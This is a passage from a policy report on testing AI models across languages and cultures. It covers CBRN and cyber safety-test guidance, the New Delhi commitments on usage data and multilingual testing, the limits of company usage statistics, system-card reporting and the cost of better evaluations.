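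The third exercise began to address this problem. Kenya's team wrote ten fraud tasks of its own, some involving the phone company Safaricom and its payment service, M-Pesa. The Hindi team replaced these names with Airtel and Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognise. Ten tasks are far too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if a model failed none of them, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be about 26%. But ten tasks can still reveal a kind of failure that an American list of tasks leaves out.

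### Tests for weapons and cyberattacks

The joint exercises provided little evidence about how language affects the most severe risks. In the second, the network translated cybersecurity tests into Japanese and Korean, but its 2025 summary doesn't report how the scores compared with English. In the third, the teams varied settings in the cybersecurity tests, such as the agents' tools, but not the language.

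The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the main American AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in July 2026. The guidance says that tests for risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and from cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English, and that safeguards can be weaker in other languages. Nobody yet knows whether the weakness lies in the models or in the filters that developers put around them, so the Forum wants developers to test the two separately.

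It recommends choosing languages by risk. A developer would consider how many people speak a language, how much text exists for training, whether dangerous groups operate where people speak it, and how different its script and grammar are from those of languages already tested. The languages then fall into three tiers:

- A few high-priority languages get the full set of capability tests.
- A second group gets basic capability tests.
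- Languages with little digital text get a minimum check of safeguards, along with research to improve the tests.

Tests of deliberate misuse should cover more than ten languages, because a language's number of ordinary users is a poor guide to whether an attacker would choose it.

Some technical knowledge exists mainly in languages other than English, and a model might reveal more of it when somebody asks in those languages. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason to doubt that testing dangerous abilities in English shows the worst case, as it would in theory.

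The worst case also depends on what people could do without the model. The Forum wants developers to measure "uplift", the additional help a model gives. Suppose English speakers can find 80% of the information they need for a harmful project through a web search, and a model raises this to 85%. Speakers of another language can find only 30%, and a weaker model raises this to 60%. (These figures are invented.) The model performs better in English, but its uplift is six times as large in the other language. The Forum therefore recommends measuring what people can find by searching in each language. It adds that the same answer can be more dangerous in a country with few controls on biological materials.

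The Forum advises developers to check a model judge separately in each language before relying on its grades, and to report results by language and type of harm instead of as a single score. This advice fits the results of the joint exercises. But the brief doesn't name any languages for the top tier or set a minimum number of prompts, so one developer could follow it with 3,000 prompts per language and another with 120.

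Good tests of this kind are also hard to produce. Graders need to know both the language and a field such as virology, and export controls may limit who can see the prompts. Canada's institute used Microsoft's and Google's public translation services for its first drafts, which was reasonable for prompts about privacy or copyright. But the Forum warns that an unvetted translation service could leak prompts that contain details of weapons.

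A developer could reduce the work by first testing each language with harmless tasks of similar technical difficulty, such as questions from an ordinary chemistry course, which would not need to be kept secret. If the model did badly in a language, the developer could reasonably put that language in a lower tier for now. It would have to repeat the check with every new model, because a model that was better in that language could remove the protection.

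## The New Delhi commitments on usage data and multilingual testing

On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. In them, leading AI companies promised to publish data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and settings. With good data and tests of this kind, governments would know much more about what people outside the United States do with AI and how well it works for them.

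*The Big Picture* (2026), a summary of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, names seven international signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere) and four Indian developers (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the same companies except Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes a Chinese company, although Chinese developers make the best open models.

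### Two voluntary pledges

ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reports that, under the usage pledge, companies will publish statistics from anonymised usage data by the next AI summit. Switzerland plans to host that summit in Geneva in 2027. Companies can publish the figures themselves or contribute them to an international project. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the Indian IT ministry as hoping the data will support policy on jobs, skills and productivity.

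Under the testing pledge, companies will evaluate their systems on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and work with local organisations on tests for underrepresented languages. The companies can choose which tools and benchmarks to use and which systems to test.

The commitments require very little. As ThePrint describes them, the usage pledge doesn't require figures for each country, and the testing pledge sets no minimum number of languages. Unlike the usage pledge, the testing pledge doesn't mention publishing anything. A company could test one model on French and Spanish exam questions, keep the scores private and still meet the testing pledge's language requirement.

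Companies also face no penalty for breaking their promises. The Asia Group expects signatories to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme hosted by the OECD.

Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control.

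### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI have published usage data well ahead of the Geneva deadline. Anthropic cites its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, as part of its work on the commitments. But the series began in February 2025, a year before the summit, and Anthropic had published four of the six reports before it signed. OpenAI launched OpenAI Signals, a regular release of ChatGPT data, shortly after the summit.

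Anthropic compares countries with an index that adjusts for population:

usage index = country's share of Claude.ai use / country's share of the world's working-age population

On Anthropic's usage index, a country scores 1 if its share of Claude use matches its share of population. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, compared with 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Because of its large population, India still accounted for 5.8% of Claude.ai use in November 2025, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic's brief on the country. But India has about 18% of the world's working-age people, so its use per working-age person was about a third of the world average.

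The gap between countries has since widened slightly. Using data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of use adjusted for population, up from 45%. The adjustment stops large countries from dominating the total, so the 48% is not a share of all conversations. Within the United States, by contrast, the share of the ten highest-use states fell from 40% to 38%.

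OpenAI's latest release, *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (October 2026), is more detailed about work and covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can download the data, follow changes over time and compare them with other economic statistics.

Small choices in the method affect which people and countries these figures represent:

- OpenAI estimates a user's country from the internet address of each request, which can be wrong for people who use a VPN or a mobile network.
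- OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* assigns each user the language of the largest share of their messages. Someone who writes 40% of them in English, 35% in Telugu and 25% in Hindi therefore counts as an English user. One of its comparisons also leaves out languages with fewer than a million active users.
- OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* covers consumer accounts but not companies' accounts, and acknowledges that it probably understates business use.

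Privacy protection also makes figures less accurate for countries with few users. OpenAI uses differential privacy, which generally means adding random noise to totals so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. In a hypothetical example, noise of 50 requests would change a total of 10,000 by 0.5%, but a total of 200 by 25%. A company may reasonably decide not to publish such an unreliable number. One chart in OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* has complete estimates for 111 countries, which leaves out about 80.

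### Why users can't stand for an economy

Usage data describe the people who have adopted one product, and even a popular product misses most workers. According to SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*, ChatGPT passed 100 million weekly users in India in early 2026. That is only about 7% of the population.

Data from different products also give different pictures of work. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decisions made up 21.6% of American work requests to ChatGPT, while computer tasks had fallen to 6.7%. On Claude.ai, tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations worldwide in February 2026. The companies use different categories, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a government with only Claude's data would probably think programming was a much larger part of AI use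 than a government with only ChatGPT's data would.

Anthropic describes the work people do with Claude as "not broadly representative of the US economy". In June, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its user survey, from about 9,700 people whose answers it could link to their use of Claude. About 30% of them worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% were women.

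The survey also found that people in high-income countries thought AI could do about 10 percentage points less of their work than people in poorer countries did. Exposure scores for whole occupations show the opposite pattern, but Anthropic suggests that AI may be able to replace more of the tasks that workers in poorer countries do each day.

The difference could also come from who uses Claude in each place. In its March report, Anthropic noted that early adopters with technical, high-value uses still dominate in poorer countries, where few people use Claude. The table shows how this could reverse a comparison between two invented countries.

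| Invented country | Workers who use the product | Work AI could do, users | Work AI could do, everyone else | Work AI could do, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 40% | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| Poorer | 2% | 50% | 5% | 6% |

A survey of users would suggest that AI could do more of the work in the poorer country (50%) than in the richer one (40%). But across all workers, AI could do almost five times as much of the work in the richer country. Reweighting the survey couldn't correct this, because Anthropic's survey has no answers from people who don't use Claude.

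Some groups are missing from the usage data altogether. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot in mainland China, which has about a fifth of the world's workers and the highest exposure of any country in the Global Automation Atlas. Anthropic's figures for business software cover only requests sent directly to its own systems, so they leave out companies that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

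News coverage can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. The Financial Times headlined its story on Anthropic's January report "Rich countries' greater use of AI risks deepening inequality, Anthropic warns". *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) argues that the report doesn't really support that claim.

Anthropic's March report has some evidence that people learn by using AI. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, and the gap was still 4 points after adjusting for the task, the country and other factors. If people do learn this way, countries that start early could keep their lead. But Anthropic points out that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, which would make the remaining long-term users look more skilled. The data also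 don't show how much anyone earned by using Claude.

Usage data from an independent source would help check the companies' figures. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* compares countries using web traffic from the analytics company Similarweb. Such data don't depend on what a developer chooses to release, but they can't show what people asked.

### What usage data can show

Usage data can reveal tasks that test designers haven't thought of. In 2025, Anthropic found that people in Brazil used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average. Software engineering was still the most common use in almost every country, so a list of the most popular tasks would have hidden this difference. A developer could use this finding to decide which tests to write for Brazil.

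The ChatGPT figures show a similar gap in agent benchmarks, which concentrate on programming. If help with decisions is the largest category of work requests from Americans, these benchmarks miss much of what people ask for, even in the country they sample best.

Usage surveys can also detect benefits that exposure scores miss. In Anthropic's survey, 27% of respondents said AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. An example would be a shopkeeper who uses a chatbot instead of an accountant.

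The way companies sort the data can hide such uses again. Anthropic matches conversations to O\*NET tasks and values them at American wages, an average of $47.90 an hour on Claude.ai in February 2026. OpenAI's 165 activities come from an intermediate level of O\*NET, between its 41 general activities and its 2,087 detailed ones. A request about dividing a harvest among relatives would have to go under the nearest American category or be left unclassified.

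Anthropic also groups similar requests without using O\*NET, in clusters such as recipe requests or corporate financial analysis. If Anthropic published the largest clusters for each country, especially those that fit no O\*NET task well, test designers would have a list of work that the American database leaves out. The list would still miss work that nobody has yet tried to do with Claude.

The company could go further and publish success rates by language. It already uses Claude to rate whether conversations succeed, and it adjusted for country and language when it studied experienced users. A low success rate in Bengali would be a reason to test Bengali more thoroughly. However, model judges are often less reliable outside English, so native speakers would need to check a sample of Claude's ratings.

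### Multilingual results in system cards

Developers usually publish test results for a new model in a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Caciolai and colleagues, who built Meta's eleven-language phone test, note that one 2026 system card gave no multilingual results and that others rely on question-and-answer sets. For example, the three multilingual scores quoted earlier for Claude Mythos 5 all come from exam questions.

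Anthropic describes a broader programme in its July 2026 account of its voluntary commitments. It says its system cards include multilingual benchmarks and its evaluations "increasingly use natively authored prompts, native-speaker judgment, and culturally grounded tasks". The account doesn't give the number of languages, prompts or graders, so readers can't tell how large the increase is.

Some signatories do more than the pledge requires. Anthropic publishes its Global MMLU scores separately for each language. Meta's phone test also reports agents' scores by language, though Hindi is the only Indian language it includes. The Asia Group reports that Anthropic is working on locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations: Karya, which collects language data; Digital Green, which advises farmers; and Adalat AI, which builds tools for courts. Tests of farm advice could cover some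 of the work that GDPval's selection rule excludes.

Exam questions remain popular because they are cheap, software can mark them in seconds, and developers can compare scores with those of older models. The pledge's free choice of benchmarks is also useful because a fixed list could have kept companies using translated MMLU long after better tests existed.

That freedom lets a developer choose tests on which its models do well. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the pledge but worry that it could become "a mere box-checking exercise". They cite a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of speakers in only one benchmark. They also note that many multilingual tests aren't designed for a particular field. For example, a health test translated from English into an Indian language might contain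 few of the questions that Indian patients ask about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in most Western countries.

### A useful entry in a system card

Readers need to know where the tasks came from, how many there were, who wrote them and who graded the answers. The table shows an invented example for one language and one kind of work.

| Information | Invented entry |
|---|---|
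| Work the result is about | Written customer requests to phone companies in Telangana, India |
| Source of the tasks | 200 requests from three companies' records |
| Language | 150 written in Telugu, 50 translated from English |
| Left out | Phone calls, and messages in Telugu written with Latin letters |
| Success rate | 61% in Telugu (margin of about 7 points), 78% in English |
| Rural customers | 50% (40 tasks, margin of about 15 points) |
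| Graders | Two people in Hyderabad for each answer, who agreed 88% of the time |
| Model judge | Missed 30% of the failures that people found |

A phone company in Hyderabad could use this entry to plan how many staff should check the agent's work, and would know that it still had to test phone calls. It couldn't learn either of these things from an average score across 20 languages.

The entry for rural customers covers only 40 tasks, so the developer can't be sure that the model does worse for them, but it has a reason to collect more tasks. The entry for the model judge includes the failures the judge missed because a high rate of agreement can hide them, as in the Japanese safety tests.

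### What better testing would cost

The figures OpenAI published for GDPval allow a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose a developer wants 200 new office tasks in one language, and writing and solving each one costs $361, the average cost of having a professional do a GDPval task. The model attempts each task three times. Two people grade every attempt, and each spends an hour on it at $40 an hour, the lowest rate OpenAI paid its experts.

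The right-hand column below uses $10 an hour, roughly what the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index had earned on average, and assumes that the cost of writing tasks falls in proportion.

| Cost | At $40 an hour | At $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and solving 200 tasks, once | $72,000 | $18,000 |
| Grading one model's answers | $48,000 | $12,000 |
| One language, first model | $120,000 | $30,000 |
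| 20 languages, first model | $2.4 million | $600,000 |
| 20 languages, each later model | $960,000 | $240,000 |

These estimates leave out recruitment, software and the fees for running the models. The lower rate might also be too little to attract an experienced accountant or nurse, and one could object to paying people less than American graders for the same work.

Even at the higher rate, testing 20 languages would cost $2.4 million, which a large developer could afford. That is 1.2% of the $200 million Anthropic committed in June 2026 to a fund for research on AI's economic effects. The same cost could be prohibitive for a small developer such as Soket or for a university laboratory.

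Safety tests need more prompts, but each answer takes less time to grade. Grading safety tests in ten languages, estimated earlier at 5,000 hours, would cost $200,000 at $40 an hour, not including writing the prompts.

No developer could do this for every language. Running the office test in all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would cost $840 million for a single model, and many languages have too few professional speakers to write and grade it. Testing only a subset, as the pledge allows, is therefore reasonable. A developer could still explain how it chose the languages and list the ones it didn't test that have many users.

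Time may be a more serious obstacle than money. Grading one model in one language would take 1,200 hours, so ten graders working full time would need three weeks. A company in close competition is unlikely to delay a release that long for each of 20 languages. It could publish the exam scores and a basic safety check at release, then add the results for office work a month or two later. Customers who adopted the model in the meantime would rely on weaker evidence.

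Developers also have a good reason to keep most tasks secret, because other companies could train their models on published ones. Publishing some tasks and keeping the rest private, as OpenAI did with GDPval, is a workable compromise. Developers can report how many tasks there were and who graded them without revealing the tasks themselves.

### Tests that local institutions run

Bhatia and colleagues want organisations independent of AI companies to run evaluations, and local experts, speakers of the language and likely users to help design them. They give the example of Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, developed with Indian community health workers. The health workers explained which terms people use when they ask about health and how long they want the answers to be, neither of which a translator could have learned from an American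 test.

Local institutions could also choose tasks that a developer has little commercial reason to test, and hide them from all developers. Some suitable organisations already exist. The Asia Group reports that 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit. The Indian government also introduced BODH, a platform for testing AI models on health data while protecting patients' privacy.

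Local control doesn't guarantee a good test. A national institute could favour its country's own models, or write every task in the language of the capital. Its experts may disagree with one another, as the doctors in Kano did. Scores would also be hard to compare if every country wrote a different test. Institutions could reduce this problem by sharing some carefully translated tasks and writing the rest locally.

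Independent evaluators also need access and money. According to Bhatia and colleagues, AI companies' current policies discourage independent testing. Some companies give researchers special access, but they then decide who evaluates their models. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to promise not to penalise or threaten legal action against researchers who test their models in good faith, as many already do for people who look for security flaws. This promise would cost a developer almost nothing. The signatories could pay for the grading through a shared fund and let someone else choose the evaluators.
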